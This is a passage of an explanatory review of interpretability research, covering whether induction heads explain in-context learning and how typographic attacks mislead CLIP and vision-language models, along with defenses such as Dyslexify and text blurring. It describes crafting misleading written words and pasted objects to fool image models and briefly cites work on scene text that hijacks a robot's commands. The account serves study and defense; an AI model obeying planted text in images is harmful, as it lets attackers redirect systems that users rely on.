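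In the small attention-only models, induction heads appeared to account for almost all in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of training. This is strong causal evidence, but unlike in the smeared-key experiment, the paper doesn't state the expected result beforehand.

Strangely, removing most other heads increased in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a model can predict some tokens from either its general knowledge of language or the context. If an ablation damages the general knowledge, the context makes more of a difference, so the score indicates more in-context learning even though the model has become worse overall.

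Ablations are harder to interpret in models with MLPs. In an attention-only model, the heads' contributions to the logits nearly add up, so it makes sense to remove them one by one. An MLP can combine the outputs of several heads. Removing a head might then disrupt neurons that don't really depend on it, or have little effect because another head compensates. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head had the opposite of the usual effect on the score, and the researchers don't know why. They conclude that induction heads are the primary mechanism of in-context learning in small attention-only models, but they consider the evidence only suggestive for small models with MLPs.

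Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reported a more direct test of the algorithm in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. In two-layer attention-only models, Redwood's researchers replaced a head's attention pattern with an idealized one and measured how much of the head's contribution this preserved. For the previous-token head, a pattern that attended only to the previous token preserved 99%. For the induction head, a pattern that attended to exact matches and to the first token in the text preserved about 65%. Also allowing matches on two tokens in a row added another 10 percentage points, which left about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained.

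### The case for large models

Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on their six larger models. They estimate that the cost of a full set grows with the number of parameters to the power of 1.33, which makes it about 10,000 times higher for the 13-billion-parameter model than for the 13-million-parameter one. Their case for large models depends on other evidence. They rated six lines of evidence by how well each supports the claim that induction heads are responsible for *most* in-context learning:

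| Line of evidence | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Smeared keys shift both | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Ablating the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong | Medium | Not tested |
| The heads can also do abstract tasks | – | – | Plausibility only |
| The known mechanism should help in-context learning | Weak | – | – |
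| Large models resemble small ones | – | – | Analogy only |
| **Overall** | **Strong** | **Medium** | **Medium** |

For the more modest claim that induction heads are responsible for *some* in-context learning, the overall ratings are strong for both kinds of small model and medium for large ones.

The evidence on abstract tasks comes from a few heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that meet the definition of an induction head but do more than copy. One helps with translation by attending to the word that should come next in a version of the sentence in another language. Another works on lines such as "April frog: 0" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a color and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. On a range of similar problems, this head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right type. These examples were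 selected, so they don't show how much in-context learning depends on such heads.

The medium rating for large models is based on correlation, and even that correlation is loose because the researchers saved snapshots of these models only each time the number of training steps doubled. One snapshot came at about 2.15 billion tokens and the next at 4.3 billion or later, so at most one falls within the window of 2.5 to 5 billion. The heads could easily have formed a billion tokens before or after the jump without the researchers noticing.

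Large models have more heads, and many of these could work together across layers in mechanisms unrelated to induction. If these mechanisms also formed during the phase change, they could together contribute more to in-context learning than the induction heads do, and the curves would still rise together. Olsson and colleagues consider this the most compelling alternative to their hypothesis. The one-layer smeared-key model can't rule it out, because mechanisms that need several layers can't form in it.

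The mechanism could also change later in training. After the phase change, the score was about the same for a two-layer model as for the 13-billion-parameter one, which surprised the researchers. They point out that models get better at predicting the 50th token as training continues, and improving on that by another 0.4 nats probably becomes harder. New mechanisms may therefore begin to produce some of that improvement without changing the score, so the researchers consider their argument stronger for the phase change than for fully trained models.

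## Later tests of induction heads in larger models and other tasks

Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022 that induction heads produce most in-context learning in large models too. If so, removing the heads from a large model should destroy most of this ability, and a model that hardly develops them should learn little from context. Other researchers have since tested both predictions. Whether the results support the hypothesis depends mostly on the definition of "in-context learning".

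### Two meanings of in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much a model's loss falls over a long text, but many other researchers use the term to mean few-shot learning. For example, a model given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Kenya:" should answer "Nairobi". A head that only copies can't supply this answer, because the word isn't in the prompt, but it can still lower the loss late in a long text, where many names and phrases recur.

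Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, recommend calling the first measure the *token-loss difference* to avoid confusion with few-shot ability. The two overlap in few-shot tasks whose answer appears in the prompt, and the 2022 account's predictions have been most accurate on those tasks.

### How and when induction heads form

In *What needs to go right for an induction head*, Singh and colleagues trained two-layer, attention-only transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained two images, each with a random label, and then a query that matched one of the images. Accuracy stayed near 50% while the model guessed between the two labels, then jumped to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

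To find out why the change was sudden, they used *clamping*, which fixes some activations throughout training as if the model had already learned that part of the circuit. They identified three parts: the previous-token head, the step where the induction head matches the query to the right example, and the step where it copies that example's label.

When the researchers supplied the first part, the jump took about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. The loss fell smoothly when only the copying was left to learn, and nearly smoothly when only the matching was left. The jump therefore seems to come from parts that have to develop together, rather than from one part that must form first. The reason can be seen in a simple model whose output depends on a product a · b · c, where improving a changes almost nothing while b and c are still close to zero.

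Clamping also explained some delays in learning. More kinds of image slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while more labels slowed copying but not matching. Singh and colleagues suggest that such measurements could predict a network's behavior without a full training run, though here they used them to explain delays they had already seen.

Aoyama and colleagues, whose formula estimates when the heads form from batch size and context size, also studied whether they form at all. They trained 60 small models on artificial text and varied two properties of its repetitions. *Frequency* is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token A, and *reliability* is how often the second A has the same successor as the first. The boundary between models with and without induction heads was roughly

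reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

The heads need a reliability of about 0.2 if half of all tokens are repeats, and about 0.89 if only one in a hundred is. Aoyama and colleagues appear to have estimated both formulas from the same runs they used to check them, so the formulas fit those runs well but did not predict them in advance.

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) estimated how sensitive each attention head in a two-layer model with 3 million parameters was to each training token. This picked out tokens that complete a repeated phrase, such as the second "cat" in "the cat … the cat". They predicted that giving these tokens less weight in training would delay or prevent induction heads, and that giving them more would speed up their formation, then tested this by retraining. Four runs with a weight of zero produced almost no induction heads. With double or quadruple weight, the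 heads formed sooner and became stronger, and models with quadruple weight often had three, compared with one or two normally. Anyone who knew what induction heads do could have guessed the direction of these effects without the sensitivity estimates.

The same method yielded a less obvious prediction about the parentheses task, in which models learn either a counting rule or a nesting rule. Wang and Murfet added training strings chosen to make the nesting rule harder, and all 100 retrained models adopted the counting rule. Strings chosen to make the counting rule harder moved models toward nesting, as predicted. But measurements showed that these strings had instead made the nesting rule easier, so the predicted mechanism was wrong.

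### Function-vector heads

For few-shot tasks whose answer isn't in the prompt, Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with a rival. Eric Todd, Roee Hendel and their colleagues had found, in separate studies, that a compact vector can represent a few-shot task. Adding this *function vector* to a model's activations can make the model perform the task without any examples. The attention heads that carry it are *function-vector heads*, and Yin and Steinhardt found them in three steps:

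1. Average a head's output over prompts that demonstrate a task correctly.
2. Shuffle the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Replace the head's output on a shuffled prompt with the average, and measure how much this helps the model give the right answer.

"Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?" (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) scored the attention heads of 12 Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, for both induction and function vectors. The top 2% of heads for each score had no overlap in seven models and 5 to 15% overlap in the other five. The two scores were still related, since in most models function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa.

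Yin and Steinhardt then ablated up to 20% of the heads and measured accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the gap grew with model size. Removing induction heads also reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, but when they left the top function-vector heads intact, this difference nearly vanished in models with more than a billion parameters.

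The token-loss difference, by contrast, depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although this gap narrowed as models grew. Much of the conflict with the 2022 study therefore comes from the choice of measure.

The comparison somewhat favors function-vector heads, because the researchers selected them for their effect on few-shot tasks but selected induction heads only for where they attend on random tokens. Using different tasks for selection and testing reduces this advantage, but 11 of the 19 test tasks came from the same collection as the selection tasks. The small effect of removing induction heads is more informative, because the selection method did not guarantee it.

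Other ablations look better for induction heads. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer of models they had trained on ordinary text:

| Model size | Change in few-shot score without induction heads | Change without random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 130 million | −22.6% | +17.0% |
| 500 million | −14.6% | −4.2% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% |

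They also cite a study by Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova in which removing a few induction heads cut few-shot gains on abstract patterns by up to about 32%. Yin and Steinhardt object that some of the heads removed in such studies may also carry function vectors. In several of Sabry and Belz's tasks, the answer is an item from a list in the prompt, which a copying head can supply. The 17% improvement from removing random heads also shows that the smallest model's results are noisy.

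Ablation can understate the importance of an induction head because other heads can compensate for its removal. In the image-labeling experiment, Singh and colleagues found that the strongest induction head could reach about 98% accuracy alone, and so could the remaining heads without it. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that removing the single strongest induction head clearly impaired copying in three small models but had weak or insignificant effects in the GPT-2 family. According to *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), five identified induction heads accounted for only 60.8% of a model's gain from copying. Much of the rest came from connected heads that did almost nothing when tested individually. A list of the top-scoring heads may therefore omit much of the mechanism.

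How much a model relies on induction heads also depends on how researchers build it. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, compared an ordinary 36-layer model with 3 billion parameters to two alternatives. One started with four layers and grew by duplicating blocks of layers, and the other ran one block twice. Removing induction heads lowered few-shot performance and raised loss on late tokens more in the alternatives than in the ordinary model. In the grown model, most strong induction heads descended from heads that formed early and were then duplicated. Function-vector heads remained important in these models too, but their importance relative to induction heads evidently varies.

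### Training models with less copying

Ablating induction heads in a trained model measures their effect on that model, but they could also matter by helping other heads develop during training. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads emerge around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise with the induction heads. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early on and lost them later, while no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to function vectors, and suggest testing this by removing induction heads during training.

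Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran a similar experiment. They trained a one-billion-parameter model with a method they call HAPAX. Whenever a pair of neighboring tokens had already occurred in the context, they left the pair's second token out of the training loss, so copying it could not lower the loss. This excluded 31.7% of 41.7 billion training tokens.

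The HAPAX model ended up 66% less accurate than an ordinary model at continuing repeated random sequences. Only one of its heads ever had a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 of 128 in the ordinary model, and there was no sudden change during training. The number of excluded tokens wasn't the cause. After 5,000 steps, a control model with the same number of tokens excluded at random copied with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for HAPAX.

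On 34 few-shot tasks that require generating an answer, the HAPAX model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears in the examples by chance. When Şahin and colleagues excluded such cases, HAPAX scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. The two models learned to do these tasks at about the same time, and function-vector heads still formed in the HAPAX model.

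These results contradict the prediction that a model with little induction should have little few-shot ability. They also count against the stepping-stone conjecture, though not decisively, because the HAPAX model still had some prefix matching, and that small amount might be enough. The main comparison used one run per condition, and accuracy was low on many tasks (4.3% and 6.1% on translation). A run with a 2.8-billion-parameter model showed similar trends.

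The token-loss difference, by contrast, jumped in the ordinary model but got worse over training in the HAPAX model. The design partly explains this, since HAPAX gave the model no reason to predict repeated text. But the ordinary model also showed no jump on tokens that copying can't predict. The sudden improvement that the 2022 study set out to explain therefore seems to consist mostly of copying.

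Sabry and Belz tried the reverse and mixed repeated random sequences into early training. The two smaller models developed slightly more induction heads, and these appeared in earlier layers, but few-shot benchmark scores barely changed. At one billion parameters, the model trained on ordinary text had 12 heads with signs of induction and the best modified model had only 6, so this comparison doesn't test the effect of extra induction.

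### Tasks that copying can't solve

If induction heads don't explain such tasks, other circuits must. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, trained a small transformer with two attention layers on a task they call in-context meta-learning. The model saw four items with their labels and had to label a fifth item. There were three possible tasks, each with its own assignment of labels to items, so the model had to infer from the examples which task applied. Accuracy rose in three phases:

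| Accuracy | Information used | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 30–40% | The query alone | Both layers attend to the query |
| About 75% | The query and the labels in the prompt | The first layer attends to the labels, the second to the query |
| 100% | The query and the complete examples | The first layer joins each item to its label, the second combines the results |

The second circuit's accuracy can be predicted numerically. Suppose there are only two tasks and no two items share a label within a task. The query then has two possible labels, and if one of them appears beside another item in the prompt, it can't be the answer. With K items in total and four of them in the prompt, this happens with probability p = 4/(K − 1). The model should be right with probability p + (1 − p)/2, which is 79% for 8 items, 63% for 16 and 56% for 32. Minegishi and colleagues found almost exactly these accuracies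 in models restricted to this circuit. The formula also implies that the second phase should fade as K grows, and unrestricted models with 128 or 256 items skipped it.

If a circuit doesn't use the pairing between items and labels, shuffling the labels shouldn't reduce its accuracy much either. Accuracy on shuffled examples rose when the second circuit formed. Minegishi and colleagues think similar circuits explain why large language models do nearly as well with random labels as with correct ones, but that result was already known. They also found attention patterns in GPT-2 XL that resemble those of the third circuit, but they didn't test whether the model depends on them.

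With two heads per layer, accuracy rose smoothly even though the attention patterns still changed abruptly. A smooth loss curve in a large model is therefore weak evidence that no new circuit has formed.

In larger models, some ways of using context develop long after induction heads. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, tested 17 language models on invented grammars. A prompt might define the endings "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many, and give "zud-or-um" as the form for one big zud. Asked for many big wugs, a model that applies the definitions writes "wug-or-nak", while one that copies the nearest example's endings writes "wug-or-um". Six models mostly preferred the copied answer, eight preferred the correct one and three fell in between. Size alone didn't determine which answer a model preferred, since Pythia with 12 billion parameters preferred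 the copied one and Qwen3 with 1.7 billion did not.

Yang and colleagues also followed the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 through training. Between 336 and 630 billion training tokens, the requested meaning ("many") began to influence the answer more than the nearest example did. Accuracy passed chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model could write the correct form without being offered choices at about 3.6 trillion. By contrast, the phase change reported in 2022 was over by 5 billion tokens. The researchers also tried to suppress copying in a smaller model by penalizing ten copying heads. The heads stopped attending to the misleading ending, but the model still never produced the correct form.

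### What remains of the 2022 claim

Later tests support the account of copying. Induction heads form in models of many sizes and help them continue repeated text, and researchers can speed up or prevent their formation by changing the training data. The claim about loss holds in a narrower form, that the heads explain the early jump because so much text repeats itself. In the larger models tested so far, the hypothesis has failed as a general account of few-shot learning.

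The strongest defense of Olsson and colleagues is that they defined in-context learning by loss and rated their evidence for large models as only medium. They also described induction heads that match by meaning instead of exact tokens. By that broader description, some function-vector heads could count as mature induction heads, since many of them start out as induction heads. Minegishi and colleagues' final circuit also begins as an induction circuit does, by joining each item to the label that follows it.

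This is a reasonable defense of a role in development, but it makes the hypothesis less useful for prediction. If the heads that matter no longer score high on prefix matching, researchers can't use the score to predict which ablations will harm few-shot learning. A stricter test would be to train a large model with no prefix matching at all, which may be hard to achieve. When Şahin and colleagues inserted previous-token information into an untrained model, its highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122.

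## Constructed inputs: written words that mislead CLIP

Researchers can test an explanation of a trained model, without retraining the model, by constructing an input that should mislead it if the explanation is right. The best-known example concerns CLIP, an image-recognition model that OpenAI announced in January 2021. Two months later, in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported that a single neuron in CLIP can respond to a thing, to drawings of it and to its written name. They also showed that a word written on an object can make CLIP misclassify the object, which they called a typographic attack.

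### How CLIP chooses a label

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which produces a vector. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained the two on 400 million captioned images from the internet, so that an image's vector would match the vector of its own caption better than those of other captions (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). To classify an image, a user only has to supply the category names, as OpenAI's *CLIP* explains. The text encoder turns each name into a vector, and the model picks the name whose vector is closest in direction to the image's. Researchers call this *zero-shot* classification because it needs no labeled examples of the categories.

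Goh and colleagues simplified the calculation to show what each neuron contributes:

score = (xᵀ · W · t) / (|x| · |t|)

Here x lists the activations of the neurons near the end of the image encoder, t is the vector for the label, and W is a matrix. W · t lists one weight per neuron, and each neuron adds its activation times its weight to the label's score. The researchers admit that this approximation is somewhat extreme, and they checked it on words for emotions. For each word, they raised the activation of the neuron with the largest weight while the model processed a blank image. The word's score rose, as the formula implied.

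A *linear probe* works similarly but doesn't use the text encoder. Researchers train a simple classifier on the neurons' activations, which gives each category a fixed set of weights. Goh and colleagues used the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs.

### From a neuron to an attack

One of the neurons responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comic-book drawings of him, and to an image of the word "spider". Goh and colleagues compared it to a human neuron that responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. A person detector in an older image network did not respond significantly to drawings or text.

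These neurons suggest a way to mislead the model:

1. The written word activates the neuron even when the thing itself is absent.
2. The neuron's activation raises the score of a certain class.
3. Writing the word on some other object should therefore raise that class's score, and may change the label.

The inference predicts which way a label's score will move, but not how often the label will change. In an invented example, a photograph of a poodle activates a dog neuron at 5 and a finance neuron at 0. The label "poodle" has a weight of 1 on the dog neuron, and "piggy bank" has a weight of 2 on the finance neuron, so "poodle" wins by 5 to 0. If a written "$$$" raises the finance neuron to 3, "piggy bank" scores 6 and wins. If it raises the neuron only to 2, "piggy bank" scores 4 and the label stays "poodle."

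CLIP does have a finance neuron. According to OpenAI, neuron 1330 responds to piggy banks and also to the string "$$$", and adding the string to a picture of a dog made the model classify the dog as a piggy bank. To measure how often this works, Goh and colleagues wrote each text in the same eight places on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They counted an attack as successful if the target class became the model's first choice and hadn't been before. With linear probes, the results included these:

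| Target class | Written text | How they found the text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | From a neuron | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | Search of class names | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | From a neuron | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | $$$ | From a neuron | 36.4% |

Each of these texts changed about 7 to 8% of the pixels. The most effective attack in the article succeeded 97% of the time. The dog is a real but favorable example, since the same text failed on nearly two-thirds of the photographs.

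Handwritten words can also mislead CLIP. In the most famous demonstration, Goh and colleagues put a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. The attack needs no software or access to the model, but a single photograph doesn't give a success rate. The best large measurement of zero-shot attacks with handwriting came four years later in *SCAM*, by Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025). They photographed objects next to sticky notes with unrelated words on them and had each model choose between the object's name and the written word. One of OpenAI's original CLIP models, of the same general design as the one Goh and colleagues studied, was right 97.8% of the time when the researchers covered the words and 36.6% when they didn't.

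### Who predicted what

The article presents the attacks as a test of an idea that came from studying the neurons. It describes how strongly they react to text, raises the possibility that handwriting could fool the model, and then reports the experiment. The article's contribution statement gives more of the history. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to observe that it was learning to read. After the team discovered that CLIP was using text to classify images, Radford proposed typographic attacks as a promising research direction. Chelsea Voss then confirmed that the attacks were real, using both linear probes and zero-shot classification.

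The proposal came before Voss's tests, so it was an advance prediction in that limited sense. But the team already knew that text in an image affected the model's classifications, which made it easy to predict that misleading text would cause misclassifications. It is unclear from the statement whether the team made the earlier discovery by studying neurons or by looking at the model's outputs. If it came from outputs, interpretability contributed little to the general idea of the attack.

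Someone who had never looked inside CLIP could also have thought of misleading it with written words. Radford and colleagues had included text recognition among the tasks on which they tested CLIP, so its ability to read was already known. In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) suggest an explanation for the confusion that doesn't depend on studying neurons either. In ordinary photographs, text on products and signs often appears next to the thing it names, so training on such photographs does little to teach a model to tell them apart. The apple example is especially weak evidence for the value of studying neurons, because the text on the apple is just the name of the target class, and Goh and colleagues found "iPod" by searching through short class names for ones that worked.

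The neurons did help with the choice of words. "Trash", "meow" and "$$$" aren't names of ImageNet classes, so a search of class names would have missed them. The researchers found them by looking for neurons that were sensitive to particular text. "$$$" is the most impressive because it isn't a word, though a person asked to think of text associated with piggy banks might also have come up with dollar signs. "Meow" is notable because it favored one breed of cat.

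It is hard to judge how much the neurons helped, because Goh and colleagues don't report how many neuron-based texts they tried and dropped. "Shark", which came from the search, also beat two of the three neuron-based texts in the table. In a fair comparison, one person would choose texts for a random set of target classes by studying neurons, another would choose texts for the same classes by guessing, and every choice would be scored. Goh and colleagues did score each text on a large set of photographs, but they selected the texts.

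The attacks also don't prove that the proposed neuron causes the error, because adding "$$$" to an image changes many activations at once. To show that the finance neuron is responsible, researchers would have to hold it at its normal value while the text is present and check whether CLIP recognizes the dog again. *Reading Isn't Believing* (Noever and Noever, 2021) soon produced more examples and concluded that CLIP tends to "read first, look later", but this describes the behavior rather than its cause. Other researchers later found different ways to build misleading images from features, including by using neurons' indirect effects.

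### Separating reading from seeing

If CLIP could read only through neurons that link a word to its meaning, it should fail to read strings that have no meaning. Materzyńska and colleagues tested this with pictures of 20,000 real words and 20,000 random strings of three to eight letters. They checked whether the image encoder's vector for each picture matched the right string out of 20,000. It did for 76% of the real words and 62% of the nonsense strings, nearly all of which CLIP can never have seen. CLIP must therefore have some way of representing spelling that doesn't depend on meaning.

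The image encoder also links written words to the things they name. When Materzyńska and colleagues replaced the text labels with pictures of the written class names, the image encoder alone matched ImageNet photographs to the right word 10.6% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance. The multimodal neurons fit this result but can't account for the first. Goh and colleagues had found a few neurons that respond to spelling, such as one for words ending in "-ing", and suspected these help with words the model can't fully read.

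Materzyńska and colleagues then tried to remove CLIP's ability to read. They trained a matrix to project its 512-dimensional vectors onto 256 dimensions, keeping information about objects and discarding information about written words. The training used only computer-generated text. On 180 photographs of objects with misleading labels, the projection raised accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2%. Accuracy at matching pictures of real words to their spelling fell from 76.3% to 1.4%. The projection also removed some other information, since accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 56.7% to 50.4%.

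This suggests that the two abilities are mostly separable in the encoder's final output. It doesn't reveal which components put the written word there.

### Removing the heads that read

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for those components in versions of CLIP that use a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra *class token* gathers information from the patches through attention, and its final vector represents the whole image. A written word can affect the label only if some attention head moves information about it from the patches to the class token.

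The researchers trained linear probes to identify either the object or the written word from the class token at each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word was scarce in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network. By the last layer, a probe identified the word more than 99% of the time.

To find the heads responsible, they added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs. For each head they computed

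text score = attention to patches with text / attention to all patches

and added this up over the photographs. A few heads scored far above the rest, and the probes' accuracy on words rose only after the layers that contained them. The most extreme head in the smallest model also reacted strongly to some unaltered photographs, and many of these turned out to have watermarks or copyright notices.

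The defense, called Dyslexify, goes through the heads from the highest score down and blocks each one from writing to the class token. It keeps a change only if accuracy on attacked images improves, and it stops before accuracy on ordinary images falls by one percentage point. It blocked 8 of 144 heads in the smallest model and at most about 10% of the heads in any model.

Hufe and colleagues also tested the cause more directly by changing how much the selected heads directed the class token's attention to itself instead of to the image patches. Typographic attacks became less effective when they increased this self-attention and more effective when they reduced it. This is better causal evidence than the original attacks gave for the finance neuron, because the image stayed the same and only the heads changed.

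If these heads carry written words to the class token, a second prediction is that removing them should damage the model's ability to read. Hufe and colleagues say they expected this, and their results showed it. In a test of recognizing printed words from a short list, accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0% for the smallest model and from 74.8% to 54.5% for the largest. The largest model could still read more than half of the words, so the selected heads are not its only route for text.

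The defense works, but a simpler one works better. At a reviewer's suggestion, Hufe and colleagues added a baseline that finds text with ordinary text-detection software and blurs it before CLIP processes the image. The table gives accuracy on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes with a wrong label written on each one:

| CLIP model | No defense | Heads removed | Text blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
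| ViT-B | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% |

Neither defense lowered accuracy by as much as one percentage point on images of the same classes without added text. Removing heads is more practical because it is done once, while blurring requires running a text detector on every image. But someone who wanted only the most accurate classifier could have used blurring, which doesn't require knowing about the heads.

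Handwritten notes are a stricter test of the mechanism, because Hufe and colleagues had used computer-generated text to choose the heads. On RTA-100, a set of 1,000 images with handwritten notes, removing heads raised accuracy by 12 to 17 points, with ViT-L rising from 54.4% to 71.0%. On the 180 photographs from 2022, the same model improved only from 50.6% to 60.6%. Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that trains extra text to put before each label and does not use any account of the mechanism, reached 82.8% on those photographs.

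The mechanism also appeared in a medical model, built on ViT-L, that classifies photographs of skin lesions. Misleading text lowered its accuracy on one set of melanoma images from 84.1% to 62.1%. After Hufe and colleagues repeated their search on another set of lesion images and removed the heads they found, accuracy under attack rose to 81.4%.

### Finding the heads without attack labels

In 2026, researchers found better ways to locate the heads. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, point out that attention to text doesn't reveal what a head does with it. They sample random directions in a head's output and calculate how much more attention to each patch would strengthen each direction:

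effect of patch j = Aⱼ · (Vⱼ − F)

Aⱼ is the attention to the patch, Vⱼ is how strongly the patch carries the direction, and F is the attention-weighted average over all patches. If patches with text have much larger positive effects than other patches, the head probably carries information about written words. The search takes less than a minute per model. Suppressing the selected heads raised average accuracy on RTA-100 across five CLIP models from 55.1% to 71.7%.

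A second study by the same team, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), made a prediction that requires no images with added text. The researchers trained a sparse dictionary of features for each head, similar to an SAE. They reasoned that images that activate a feature for cats should have similar representations in CLIP, while images that share only some lettering should not. They therefore expected the heads whose features respond to dissimilar images to be the ones that process written words.

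They selected heads by this measure alone and then suppressed them. Average accuracy rose from 55.1% to 69.9% on RTA-100 and from 45.6% to 82.4% on the 180 photographs, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by one point. In the same comparison, Dyslexify averaged 66.1% and 63.7%. Their prediction is more convincing than the one in *Dyslexify* because the choice of heads didn't depend on how well removing them worked. But the learned features may not be essential. When the researchers used the dictionary with a text-based score like the one from their first study, accuracy on RTA-100 was 70.8%, slightly lower than with the random directions.

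### Other models and newer systems

The original neurons were found in a few CLIP models, and they are of little use for predicting how vulnerable another model will be. Westerhoff and colleagues tested 99 models of this general type on their 1,162 photographs, which cover 660 kinds of object and 206 written words. For comparison, they also tested the models on the same photographs with the words covered in the color of the note. The written words lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, but results varied widely. One design scored between 68% and 92% depending on its training data, while model size made no clear difference. Models did worse when their training images had been selected partly using OpenAI's CLIP, which suggests that the weakness can pass between models through the data.

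Many systems that answer questions about images combine an image encoder with a large language model. If the encoder's mechanism determined their behavior, systems with the same encoder should be about equally vulnerable. Four versions of one such system, LLaVA, all use an encoder from OpenAI that scored 33.9% on the photographs by itself:

| System | Words covered | Words visible |
|---|---|---|
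| LLaVA-Llama3, 8 billion parameters | 98.1% | 39.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The largest LLaVA model was much harder to mislead, although it used the same encoder. Westerhoff and colleagues think a stronger language model can compensate for a weak encoder. They also gave LLaVA a more robust encoder, with no clear gain in robustness.

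Suppressing the reading heads helps these systems much less than it helps CLIP. Hufe and colleagues had warned that this might happen, because their method protects only the class token, while systems such as LLaVA also use the patch tokens. In the first of their 2026 studies, Liu and colleagues switched off the reading heads they had located in the image encoders of seven newer systems from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families. Accuracy on questions about images with misleading text rose by between 0.01 and 1.73 percentage points. The best result for Qwen3-VL was an increase from 70.1% to 71.7%. Liu and colleagues call such gains substantial in their abstract, but the average gain in CLIP was more than 16 points. The heads may matter less in these systems, or the language model may get the text from the patch tokens by another route.

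The attacks have changed. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes research in which text in a scene hijacks a robot's commands, and itself studies text that makes a robot's model reason for too long. The multimodal neurons reported in 2021 don't predict that a system will obey written instructions, because that is a different failure from confusing a word with the thing it names.

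Some recent defenses don't use the mechanism. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) find the text in an image that is likely to affect the answer, replace it with two different texts unrelated to the question, and compare the system's answers to the edited images. They report a recovery rate of 67.9 to 75.0% and a harm rate of 0.5 to 1.1% across four systems. Like blurring, this method changes only the image, so it also works on commercial systems whose internals outsiders can't inspect.

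## Constructed inputs: other images and texts designed from features and circuits

Researchers have designed misleading inputs from several kinds of features and circuits. A typographic attack works because CLIP connects a written word to the thing it names. Other inputs exploit detectors in image networks that respond to unrelated things that look alike, such as a shark's mouth and the stitching on a baseball. Inputs for language models exploit attention heads that respond to repeated names or to particular punctuation.

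### Objects pasted into photographs

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, studied InceptionV1, an older network that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They ran a million photographs through it and recorded the activations at one random spot in each. They arranged these activations on a map, with similar ones close together, and divided the map into cells. For each cell, they generated an image that would produce the cell's average activation, and they estimated how much that activation contributes to each class:

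contribution to class c = h · g_c

Here h lists the activations, and g_c lists how fast the logit of class c rises as each activation increases.

They then looked for cells that push the network toward one of two similar classes. One cell that pushed it toward "great white shark" over "grey whale" seemed to respond both to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth and to the red stitching on a baseball. If so, adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale should push the label toward "great white shark". A small baseball did change the network's first choice to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". Other cells suggested that the network uses its detectors for steam locomotives to recognize a scuba diver's air tank, and that noodles push it toward "wok" over "frying pan".

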